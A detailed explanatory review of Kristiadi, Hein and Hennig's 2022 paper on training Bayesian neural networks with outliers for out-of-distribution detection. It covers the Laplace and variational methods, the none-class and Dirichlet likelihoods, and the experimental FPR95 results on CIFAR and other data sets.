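# "Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks" (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2022)

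## What did the paper claim, and why was the claim surprising?

*Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) examines how well classifiers recognise inputs unlike their training data. Agustinus Kristiadi, Matthias Hein and Philipp Hennig of the University of Tübingen presented it at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. They observed that Bayesian neural networks (BNNs), which keep a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed setting, did this worse than several non-Bayesian methods. They attributed the gap to the fact that the better methods had trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs and the BNNs had not.

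An image classifier for ten kinds of object assigns any picture, even one of static, ten probabilities that add up to one. The highest of these is the classifier's confidence. On an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, confidence should ideally fall to one in ten, so that the system using the classifier can stop and defer to a person. Standard networks often give high confidence instead. Many researchers expected BNNs to do better without special training, and in 2020 Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved a theorem supporting this, in a paper whose title began "Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit". The 2022 title plays on the older one. In this literature, "frequentist" loosely describes methods that don't use a distribution over the weights.

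### One setting of the weights, or many

A toy classifier with two weights shows where the expectation came from. It takes two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and gives class A the probability $\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the training data, $x_1$ separates the two classes and $x_2$ is almost always zero.

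Ordinary training looks for the one setting of the weights that fits the labels best, with a penalty on large weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains this in Bayesian terms. The usual penalty corresponds to a prior belief that the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct labels. The best setting is therefore the most probable one given the prior and the data, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Suppose this estimate is $w=(2,1)$.

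Because $x_2$ hardly varied in training, the data barely constrain $w_2$, and the settings $(2,-1)$ and $(2,3)$ might fit almost as well as the MAP setting. The posterior is the probability distribution over settings given the data, and a Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Suppose, for simplicity, that the posterior gives each of these three settings a probability of one third. On a familiar input, $(1,0)$, all three give class A a probability of 0.88, so averaging changes nothing. On the unfamiliar input $(0,4)$, the MAP network gives 0.98, while the three settings give 0.02, 0.98 and almost 1, which average to 0.67. As $x_2$ grows further, the MAP network's confidence climbs towards 1, but the average stays at two-thirds because one of the three settings gives class A a probability near 0.

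For a real network $F$ with weights $\theta$, trained on data $\mathcal{D}$, the average becomes an integral:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int \mathrm{softmax}(F(x;\theta))\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta$$

Softmax turns a network's raw scores for the classes into probabilities. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over millions of weights, so practical BNNs replace it with a simpler distribution and usually average predictions over random draws from it.

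The Laplace approximation (LA) starts from a trained network. At the MAP weights the slope of the loss is zero, so nearby the loss is roughly a constant plus a curvature term, which corresponds to a Gaussian posterior centred at those weights. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes its spread, is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply, because a small change in the weights there makes the fit much worse, and wide where the loss is flat. The full matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, so users keep only a compressed form, or apply the method to the last layer and leave the other weights at their MAP values. The approach is still current. *laplax* (2025) introduces a software package for it and presents it as a computationally light way to make a standard network Bayesian after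 training.

Variational Bayes (VB) fits the distribution during training. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), every weight has its own distribution instead of a single value, and the algorithm adjusts these distributions to match the true posterior as closely as it can. Daxberger and colleagues note that VB requires considerable changes to the training procedure and that its optimisation is slower and often less stable.

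A Deep Ensemble (DE) averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, so disagreement between the networks lowers the confidence. It needs no posterior, and *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presented it as a non-Bayesian route to the same goal. The method can also be read as Bayesian because the averaging closely resembles a Bayesian prediction. In 2022, Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote but counted DE among the frequentist methods.

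### The guarantee of 2020

The hope that BNNs would be uncertain away from their data goes back at least to experiments by David MacKay in 1992. Theory came much later, and began with a problem in ordinary networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studied ReLU networks, a very common type that combines linear steps with the function $\max(0,z)$. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number $\delta$, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. The gap between the top score and the others then grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the confidence tends to 1. This happens for almost every starting input, under a very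 mild condition on the weights. Dividing all the scores by a constant after training, a common fix for overconfidence, does not prevent it, because the gap still grows without limit.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian over the weights puts a ceiling on this growth, and that a Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough. In a two-class network the last layer takes a list of features $\phi$, which the earlier layers have computed from the input, and multiplies it by weights $w$ to get a score $w^\top\phi$. If $w$ follows a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then the score is Gaussian too, with mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. A standard formula, the probit approximation, then gives the averaged prediction without any sampling:

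$$p(y=1\mid x,\mathcal{D})\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}}\right)$$

Far from the data the features grow in proportion to $\delta$, and so does the numerator. The variance grows with $\delta^2$, but it stands under a square root, so the denominator also grows in proportion to $\delta$ and the fraction settles at a constant. The numerator can be no larger than $\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert$, the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the variance no smaller than $\lambda_{\min}\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, that is, the variance of the Gaussian in its narrowest direction. The length of $\phi$ cancels, which leaves a cap that does not depend on the input:

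$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}\mathrm{confidence}(\delta x)\;\le\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

If $\lVert\mu\rVert=2$ and $\lambda_{\min}=1$, the fraction is about 3.19 and the cap is about 0.96. Raising $\lambda_{\min}$ to 4 halves the fraction to about 1.60 and lowers the cap to about 0.83. Complete uncertainty between two classes would be a confidence of 0.5, but the variance $\lambda_{\min}$ would have to reach about 62 to lower the cap even to 0.6. Users can widen the Gaussian by assuming a wider prior, but this also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs.

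When the Gaussian is centred at the MAP weights, the formula also preserves the classifier's accuracy, because it gives exactly 0.5 wherever the MAP network does and so leaves the boundary between the classes unchanged. The experiments supported the theorem. On a two-class problem from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the MAP network's mean confidence was 98.9% on images of random noise multiplied by 100. A last-layer Laplace approximation reduced it to 50.6%.

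The later argument depends on the theorem's limits. The theorem covers only two classes and applies to the probit approximation to the averaged prediction, not the exact integral. With ten classes, the same pattern usually appeared in experiments, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the last-layer method left mean confidence at 99.9% on noise scaled by 2,000. The authors suspected that the eigenvalues of the covariance were too small. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) conceded that the bound keeping confidence below 1 can be loose and that BNNs can remain overconfident far from the training data. They proposed adding a source of uncertainty whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data, fast enough to bring confidence down to an even split between the classes.

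Most importantly, the cap describes what happens as $\delta$ tends to infinity. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so no image can approach that limit, and Hein and colleagues had already noted that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. Scaled noise is useful for testing the mathematics, but it is no longer an image. A digit classifier is much more likely to be given a handwritten letter, which is an outlier quite close to its training data.

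### Training on outliers

Another line of work dealt with nearby outliers by collecting some and training on them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained classifier $f$ with $k$ classes and continued its training on two sets of data at once, the labelled set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}$ and a large unlabelled set of outliers $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$. Outlier Exposure (OE) minimises

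$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss, which falls as the probability of the correct label rises. The second is the cross-entropy between an even distribution over the classes and the network's prediction on an outlier, and it is lowest when all $k$ probabilities are equal. With ten classes, this term is about 2.30 for an even prediction and about 4.15 for a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, so training pushes the network away from such confident predictions on outliers. The weight of the outlier term, $\lambda$, was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. At these values, the term had a negligible effect on accuracy.

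The method would be of little use if it worked only on the kinds of outlier in the training set, so Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on different ones. For the CIFAR classifiers, they took training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, after removing every picture that also appears in CIFAR. They measured success by FPR95, the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector is set to catch 95% of outliers. Training on outliers lowered this share from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10, and from 63.5% to 28.2% for Places365, a set of photographs of scenes. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural images as outliers could detect emojis. The choice of training outliers mattered, since images distorted with noise did not improve detection of new kinds of outlier. However, Hein and colleagues, who proposed a similar method at about the same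 time, used smoothed noise as the outliers and reported lower confidence on unrelated real images.

So Hein, at least, had worked on both lines before the 2022 paper compared them. The paper opens with a chart of average confidence on images of uniform random noise, this time without any scaling. Its appendix gives figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the ideal is 10%. The MAP network's mean confidence was 82.1%, and the Laplace approximation only lowered it to 81.9%. Variational Bayes reached 52.2% and the Deep Ensemble 40.7%. Outlier Exposure reached 10.3%, with a single network and no posterior. All five had a mean confidence of about 96% or 97% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so a general loss of confidence doesn't explain Outlier Exposure's low figure on noise.

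### The argument

From this observation Kristiadi and colleagues reasoned to a diagnosis, which one can set out in four steps:

1. The guarantee for BNNs holds in the limit of infinite distance from the data. No one had shown a similar guarantee for outliers relatively close to the data.
2. In experiments on such outliers, BNNs often do poorly.
3. The best non-Bayesian methods train on outliers. BNNs had used outliers to tune settings such as the width of the prior, but not in the inference that produces the posterior.
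4. The missing outliers, and no deeper advantage of the frequentist approach, therefore explain the gap.

The example of tuning in step 3 comes from the authors' own earlier work. In 2020 Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance, a single number, to make confidence high on held-out ordinary data and low on noise. In an appendix, they also applied Laplace approximations to networks already trained with Outlier Exposure, and found that this generally improved the networks further. But they had not included the outliers in the probability model itself.

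The 2022 paper states its conclusion more strongly in the introduction than in the section that lays out the reasoning. In the introduction, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig write that their experiments validate the hypothesis that OOD training is "the cause" of the poor performance. In the reasoning section, they write only that the lack of exposure to outliers seems likely to be "a major factor" in the discrepancy.

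Either version implies that BNNs should catch up once their training includes outliers. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig suggest that others had not tried this because it was unclear how to do it. Outlier Exposure adds a term to a loss, and that term doesn't have to be a probability. A posterior comes from Bayes' rule, which needs a likelihood, the probability of each observed label given the weights. But if the labels are ten kinds of object, a picture of static has no correct label. The authors tried four ways of defining a likelihood for outliers.

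## How can outliers be put into Bayesian inference?

Bayes' rule builds the posterior from two functions of the weights:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Outliers can affect the posterior through the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$ or the prior $p(\theta)$. The prior seems easier to use because it doesn't require labels. One could multiply the usual prior by a factor that is large for weights that assign similar probabilities to all classes on the outliers, and small for other weights.

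Kristiadi and colleagues reject this in a footnote, for two reasons. The first is that the prior would depend on data, which is controversial because a prior should express beliefs held before seeing any. The second concerns VB, which adjusts an approximate posterior $q$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ lies from the prior, and it has a simple formula when both are Gaussian. A prior that contains the network's predictions on outliers is not Gaussian, so the formula no longer applies.

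This second reason is weaker than it looks. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the outlier term and let the new prior be proportional to $p(\theta)\,e^{\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$. The new divergence is then the old one minus $\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{L}(\theta)]$, plus a constant. We can still compute the old divergence with the simple formula and estimate the expectation by averaging $\mathcal{L}$ over random draws of the weights, as VB usually does with the likelihood.

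Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, later built a working method along these lines. They first do inference on a set of "context points", with a target score of zero for every class, which makes all classes equally probable. The resulting posterior becomes the prior for the main problem. With CIFAR-100 images as context points, their CIFAR-10 classifier ranked a random house-number image as more suspicious than a random CIFAR-10 image 99.4% of the time, against 93.0% for ordinary training. But they fixed the variance of $q$ at a value such as $10^{-20}$, so in effect they tested single networks rather than BNNs.

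An earlier method, introduced by Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, did use a BNN. They added noise to training inputs and trained the network to be uncertain on the noisy inputs, which they described as pseudo-data that stand in for a prior. They tested it on regression tasks, such as predicting flight delays, not on classification. Still, the 2022 abstract's claim that Bayesian methods had never considered outliers in training was too sweeping.

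The exact posterior depends only on the product of prior and likelihood, so the outlier term can go in either without changing the result. In both cases, we still have to choose how strongly an outlier counts for or against each setting of the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues offer four ways to do this, ordered from what they consider the most philosophically clean to the most heuristic. In the formulas below, $c$ is the number of classes, $p_k(x)$ is the network's probability for class $k$, and there are $m$ labelled inputs $x_i$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ outliers $\hat{x}_j$.

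### A class for everything else

The simplest answer is to give outliers a correct label. The none class (NC) method adds one output to the network, with its own weights in the last layer, and assigns every training outlier to class $c+1$. The usual log-likelihood then covers both kinds of data:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}\mid\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m_{\text{out}}}\log p_{c+1}(\hat{x}_j)$$

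The inference methods need no other changes. For the Laplace approximation, one trains the network on both the ordinary inputs and the outliers, then computes the curvature of the loss on both. For variational Bayes (VB), the expected log-likelihood includes the outliers. Each training step uses a batch of 128 outliers in addition to the 128 ordinary inputs.

The idea is older than the debate about BNNs. Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Universum Prescription*, used unlabelled images to improve ordinary classification, and compared three ways of representing "none of the above" in training. The first was an even target over the existing classes, as Outlier Exposure later used. The second was a "dustbin" class with its own weights, and the third was a "background" class whose score is a fixed constant. On CIFAR-10, the dustbin class lowered the test error from 7.02% to 6.66%, while the background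 class raised it to 8.38%. Kristiadi and colleagues cite this comparison as their reason for choosing the dustbin version. However, the comparison measured accuracy on ordinary images, so it provides little evidence of which version detects outliers better.

Guénais, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2020) had already combined an extra class for outliers with Bayesian inference in *BaCOUn*. They generated artificial outliers at the edge of the training data and trained an ordinary network to separate them from the real classes, then froze the network's features and fitted a Bayesian classifier on top. The outliers thus shaped the features before the Bayesian step, whereas in the none class method they enter the likelihood.

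The none class method assumes that the training outliers belong to no known class. This assumption caused problems for Zhang and LeCun on STL-10, a set of photographs that comes with 100,000 unlabelled images, some of which may show the known classes. Putting those images in the dustbin class raised the test error from 31.2% to 36.6%, while using images from 80 Million Tiny Images instead lowered it to 28.0%. The same problem could arise in the 2022 experiments, because their image outliers come from ImageNet, which contains many dogs and birds. Both are CIFAR-10 classes, so without filtering, some training outliers belong to a known class.

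A user must also have suitable outliers in advance. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detection methods on images of plant disease, treats an explicit outlier class as roughly an upper bound on achievable performance when the outliers are known and labelled at training time, and calls this assumption strong and demanding in practice. A smaller drawback is that a blurred photograph of a cat can lose probability to the none class, which lowers the confidence in "cat" even when that answer is right.

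### An even probability vector as the label

The other methods keep the $c$ original classes and try to express that an outlier fits all of them equally well. The soft labels (SL) method treats every label as a vector of probabilities. The label for a cat is a one-hot vector, with 1 for "cat" and 0 elsewhere, and the label for an outlier is the uniform vector $u=(1/c,\dots,1/c)$.

The likelihood must now be a distribution over probability vectors, and the standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each class. The parameters' proportions set its average vector, and their sum sets how tightly it concentrates around that average. Kristiadi and colleagues set $\alpha_k=\gamma\,p_k(x)$, so that the network's output is the average and the precision $\gamma$, which the user chooses, is the sum. This gives

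$$\log p(y\mid x,\theta)=\log\Gamma(\gamma)-\sum_{k=1}^{c}\log\Gamma(\alpha_k)+\sum_{k=1}^{c}(\alpha_k-1)\log y_k$$

where the gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial, with $\Gamma(n)=(n-1)!$ for whole numbers. Users can read the trained network's probabilities in the ordinary way, because the Dirichlet distribution plays no part in prediction.

For an outlier, this likelihood is highest when the network gives every class the same probability, $p_k=1/c$, for any $\gamma$. An outlier's label has $\log y_k=\log(1/c)$ for every class, and the $\alpha_k$ always add up to $\gamma$, so the last sum is the same whatever the network predicts. Only $-\sum_k\log\Gamma(\gamma p_k)$ depends on the prediction. Because $\log\Gamma$ is strictly convex and the $\gamma p_k$ have a fixed total, $\sum_k\log\Gamma(\gamma p_k)$ is smallest, and the likelihood highest, when all the $p_k$ are equal.

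Take one outlier, two classes and $\gamma=10$. If the network outputs $(0.5,0.5)$, the parameters are $(5,5)$ and the density at the even label is

$$\frac{\Gamma(10)}{\Gamma(5)\,\Gamma(5)}\times0.5^{4}\times0.5^{4}\approx2.46$$

If the network outputs $(0.9,0.1)$, the parameters are $(9,1)$ and the density is about 0.035. This single outlier therefore multiplies the odds of weights that give the even output, relative to weights that give the confident one, by 70. This factor depends heavily on $\gamma$, and at $\gamma=20$ it is about 2,700.

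The method fails on ordinary data because one-hot labels contain zeros and the formula takes their logarithm. With $\gamma=10$, a wrong class with an output probability of 0.2 has $\alpha_k=2$ and contributes minus infinity to the log-likelihood, while one with a probability of 0.05 has $\alpha_k=0.5$ and contributes plus infinity. If both occur for the same image, the sum is undefined. Label smoothing makes the formula computable by replacing the zeros with small positive numbers, but Kristiadi and colleagues found that the resulting models still generalised worse than models with the usual likelihood.

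Since the even label contains no zeros, the trouble arises only for the labelled data. The mixed labels (ML) method therefore leaves those data with their ordinary labels and likelihood, and uses the Dirichlet density for outliers alone:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}\mid\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m_{\text{out}}}\log p_{\text{Dir}}(u\mid\hat{x}_j,\theta)$$

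This fix makes the model harder to interpret because it now assumes two separate processes, one that assigns classes to familiar inputs and another that assigns vectors to outliers. Kristiadi and colleagues compare this to learning two tasks at once. The balance between the tasks depends on $\gamma$, which the data do not determine.

An even label is also questionable for many outliers. *Be Bayesian by Attachments to Catch More Uncertainty* (Shen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier of handwritten digits that receives a printed digit and a picture of an animal. An even label treats these outliers alike, although the printed digit has a correct answer that the classifier may well find. An even prediction can also be appropriate for a familiar input, such as a smudged digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*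 (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this uncertainty about which label is correct from uncertainty about whether the input is an outlier. The none class can represent the two separately, although Li and colleagues argue that adding a class does not address the underlying problem.

### Outlier Exposure as a likelihood

The fourth method starts from the Outlier Exposure loss, which already works well without any Bayesian interpretation, and looks for a likelihood with the same form. Kristiadi and colleagues get one by copying each outlier $c$ times and giving each copy a different label. A picture of static enters the data once as a cat, once as a dog, once as a ship and so on. The ordinary log-likelihood of these invented labels is

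$$\log p(\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}\mid\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{m_{\text{out}}}\sum_{k=1}^{c}\log p_k(\hat{x}_j)$$

The printed equation in the 2022 paper mistakenly has a minus sign on the left side only. Correcting the sign and multiplying by $1/(c\,m_{\text{out}})$ gives exactly the outlier term of Outlier Exposure, as a quantity to maximise.

In the two-class example, the average of the two log-probabilities is $-0.69$ for the output $(0.5,0.5)$ and $-1.20$ for $(0.9,0.1)$. Both this likelihood and the Dirichlet one are highest at the even output, but this one penalizes the uneven output much less. Without the factor of $1/2$ from averaging, the two invented labels have a joint probability of $0.25$ in the first case and $0.09$ in the second. The ratio is 2.8, compared with 70 for the Dirichlet likelihood.

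The constant factor does not move the peak, but it changes how narrow the posterior becomes, because the size of the log-likelihood determines how much evidence each observation provides. If there are as many outliers as labelled inputs, counting every invented label in full corresponds to an outlier weight of $\lambda=c$ in the original loss. That is 10 for CIFAR-10, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images. Kristiadi and colleagues call the factor "tempering", the usual name for raising a likelihood to a power, and describe the copied labels as a heuristic.

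### Annotators who disagree

At about the same time, Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, derived a likelihood for outliers by considering how an image comes to have a label.

Their starting point was a model that Aitchison (2020) had proposed in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*. The people who built CIFAR-10 and ImageNet discarded images whose class was unclear. In Aitchison's model, $S$ annotators label an image independently, and it enters the data set only if they all agree. If each annotator chooses class $y$ with probability $p_y$, then all of them choose it with probability $p_y^S$, and the probability that they fail to agree is

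$$P(\text{undefined}\mid x,\theta)=1-\sum_{y=1}^{c}p_y^{S}$$

The probability that annotators disagree is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when the classes share it evenly. Outlier Exposure imposes this even prediction, but here it follows from an account of labelling in which annotators who must call a radio either a cat or a dog can only guess. With two classes and ten annotators, the probability of disagreement is 0.998 for the output $(0.5,0.5)$, 0.65 for $(0.9,0.1)$ and 0.10 for $(0.99,0.01)$. The likelihood differs little between mild confidence and none, but it falls steeply as the output approaches certainty.

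Wang and Aitchison set $S=10$. Because the proportion of outliers in the training data is arbitrary, they also added one learned number that shifts the balance between defined and undefined labels. They then compared three classifiers with the same architecture: a BNN trained without outliers, a single network with Outlier Exposure, and a BNN with the new likelihood. The training outliers came from ImageNet. For the BNNs, they used a sampling method that moves through the space of weights and stores several settings along the way. They ran every experiment with six random seeds.

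For CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on house numbers, FPR95 was 28.6% for the plain BNN, 19.4% for Outlier Exposure and 12.3% for the new method. The gap between the last two is about twice its standard error. The new method also had the lowest average FPR95 on all nine other combinations of training data and test outliers. On CIFAR-100, the plain BNN beat Outlier Exposure on four of the five test sets (52.2% against 63.7% on house numbers), so BNNs did not always show the deficit that the paper set out to explain. The comparison does not include a network with a single setting of the weights trained with the new likelihood, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the likelihood and how much from averaging over many settings.

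### Describing the data or prescribing an output

In his 2020 paper, Aitchison argues that a Bayesian must derive the likelihood from the full process that generated the data, rather than just pick a sensible-looking distribution. The none class does well by that standard, because someone did separate the outliers from the other data, and the extra label records this. The disagreement model also describes a process, but only roughly. Aitchison calls it highly simplified, and the ImageNet pictures are stand-ins for images that annotators rejected. The model has some independent support. BNNs often predict better when their likelihood is raised to a power above one, and the model explains why, since agreement among $S$ annotators raises the likelihood to the power $S$. It also implies that this benefit should vanish if the network learns from every annotator's label separately. Aitchison tested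 this with about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 image and found that the benefit almost vanished.

The remaining likelihoods describe data that nobody observed. Under a Dirichlet distribution with two classes, a mean of 0.5 and $\gamma=10$, the first entry of the label would have a standard deviation of 0.15, yet it is exactly 0.5 for every outlier. The copied labels in the fourth method are just as artificial. With ten classes, the method assumes that ten annotators each picked a different class for every outlier, but annotators picking at random would do so in only about one case in 2,800.

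*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) argues that one can validly update beliefs with a loss function instead of a likelihood. If so, the Outlier Exposure loss needs no invented labels. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) accept such updates as coherent but deny that the result is usually a belief. They prove that the result is a belief only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that does not involve the weights. To check this, one converts the scaled loss back into a probability and adds up the values for all possible observations. The total must be the same for every setting of the weights. Ordinary class probabilities pass this test because they always add up to one, but tempered ones fail. For example, the square roots of $0.5$ and $0.5$ add up to 1.41, while those of $0.9$ and $0.1$ add up to 1.26.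 When a loss fails the test, McAlinn and Takanashi regard the posterior as a rule for choosing among settings of the weights, and its scale as part of the user's specification.

The none class likelihood is proper by this test, but Kristiadi and colleagues did not always use it unmodified. For VB, they multiplied the KL term by 0.1, a common setting that has the same effect as counting every observation ten times.

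## What did the experiments find?

Training on outliers made BNNs much better at detecting them on average, and BNNs with a "none" class slightly outperformed Outlier Exposure on the CIFAR data sets. But most of the gain came from outliers that look very different from the training images. The appendix shows that some combinations of method and data ruined the classifier's accuracy.

### The comparison

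Kristiadi and colleagues trained image classifiers on five data sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used LeNet, a small early convolutional network, for the first two and WideResNet-16-4, a larger 16-layer network, for the others. The training outliers were ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. The test outliers came from other sources, including other labelled data sets and synthetic noise, so a classifier could not score well just by memorising the training outliers.

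The main BNNs were a simple Laplace approximation (LA) and a variational method applied only to the last layer. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig also trained text classifiers on SST, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and TREC, which contains questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for. They ran a further test on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. A blurred photograph of a dog still has a correct label, so confidence on these images should fall only as far as accuracy does.

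The main measure of outlier detection was FPR95. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 ordinary test images and 1,000 outliers, and we choose the confidence threshold that 950 of the ordinary images exceed. If 200 of the outliers also exceed it, FPR95 is 20%. A perfect detector scores 0%, and a random one scores about 95%. For networks with a none class, confidence is the highest probability among the original classes, so an outlier assigned to the none class gets low confidence.

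In this version, ordinary inputs are the positives, and a false positive is an outlier that passes as ordinary. Hendrycks and colleagues instead counted outliers as the positives, as does the software library TorchUncertainty. The choice can change a score a lot. For a variational network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on uniform noise, Kristiadi and colleagues report an FPR95 of 100%. Yet a random ordinary image received higher confidence than a random noise image 64.8% of the time, which is better than chance. Both figures make sense if all the noise images receive nearly the same confidence and about 35% of ordinary images receive less. In that case, a threshold low enough to admit 95% of ordinary images also admits all the noise. With outliers as the positives, the same network would have an FPR95 of about 35%, because a threshold just above the noise would catch all of it and wrongly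 flag about 35% of ordinary images.

### Average results

The table gives FPR95 in percent, and lower is better. The first two columns of figures are averages over all the test outliers, and the last is for a single, difficult test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 outliers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LA | 53.6 | 81.3 | 61.4 |
| LA with none class | 20.1 | 47.4 | 59.6 |
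| Outlier Exposure | 22.8 | 54.0 | 57.8 |

Adding the none class reduced LA's average by more than 33 points on both data sets. Soft labels, which assign equal probability to every class for each outlier, had the best averages on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but did worse than the none class on the CIFAR data sets.

The small differences in the table are less reliable than the large ones. The averages cover five prediction runs, and the spread is exactly zero for methods without random draws at prediction time. This suggests that the authors trained one network per method and repeated only the predictions. The instructions for the paper's code (*Bayesian OOD Training*, published by GitHub user wiseodd, 2020) list training and evaluation scripts but don't give the number of training runs.

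If there was only one network per method, the reported spreads leave out the variation between training runs, which can be large. Even with six runs per method, Wang and Aitchison's 7-point gap on house numbers was only about twice its standard error. An average over several test sets should vary less than a result on one. A different random seed might still reverse the none class's 2.7-point lead over Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10, but it is very unlikely to account for the 33-point improvement over plain LA.

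Simple BNNs might do badly because they approximate the posterior poorly, so Kristiadi and colleagues also tested two more sophisticated methods. One was Flipout, a form of variational Bayes that reduces the noise in training by varying the random weights between examples in a batch. The other was CSGHMC, a Monte Carlo method that samples settings of the weights, as Wang and Aitchison's method did. Kristiadi (2022) explains in *Low-Cost Bayesian Methods for Fixing Neural Networks’ Overconfidence* that a Laplace approximation can be inaccurate far from the MAP weights, while a Monte Carlo method does not assume a Gaussian shape and would sample from the true posterior if it ran for long enough.

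On CIFAR-10, CSGHMC trained without outliers had an average FPR95 of 60.3%, worse than the 53.6% of simple LA. Adding a none class trained on outliers reduced CSGHMC's figure to 25.0%. So training on outliers helped a more elaborate approximation as well as crude ones, and using the more elaborate approximation did not make up for training without outliers.

The none class made CSGHMC's probabilities less reliable on ordinary images. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 1.7% to 6.2%. This may be because the extra class took some probability away from correct answers, leaving the network less confident than its accuracy warranted. ECE alone can't confirm this, because overconfidence and underconfidence both raise it.

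### Near and distant outliers

The appendix shows that results varied widely between test sets. On uniform noise, the none class reduced the FPR95 of the CIFAR-10 LA network from 92.8%, almost as bad as guessing, to 0.0%. This test set accounts for nearly half of the improvement in the six-set average. The average over the other five still fell substantially, from about 46% to 24%.

The none class helped much less when the outliers were CIFAR-100 images, as the table's last column shows. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common, but many of their images are similar. For example, a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 is an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier, even though the classifier has a class for trucks. The none class improved LA by less than two points, and about three in five outliers still passed as ordinary. Outlier Exposure did slightly better, and a Deep Ensemble, which had trained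 on no outliers, did best with 52.5%.

The reverse test, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, showed no gain from the none class either. The CIFAR-100 average covers five test sets, so the other four must have improved by at least 42 points on average to produce the overall result. On CIFAR-10, the four test sets other than uniform noise and CIFAR-100 improved from an average of about 42% to about 15%. The none class therefore helped with more than uniform noise, but not with the most similar images.

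In the summary of the thesis, Kristiadi presents training on outliers as a way to improve calibration "in the regions near the data", in contrast to the infinite distances covered by the 2020 theorem. By that standard, unscaled static and a pickup truck are both near the data. They are very different problems for someone using a truck classifier, and the none class solved only the problem of static.

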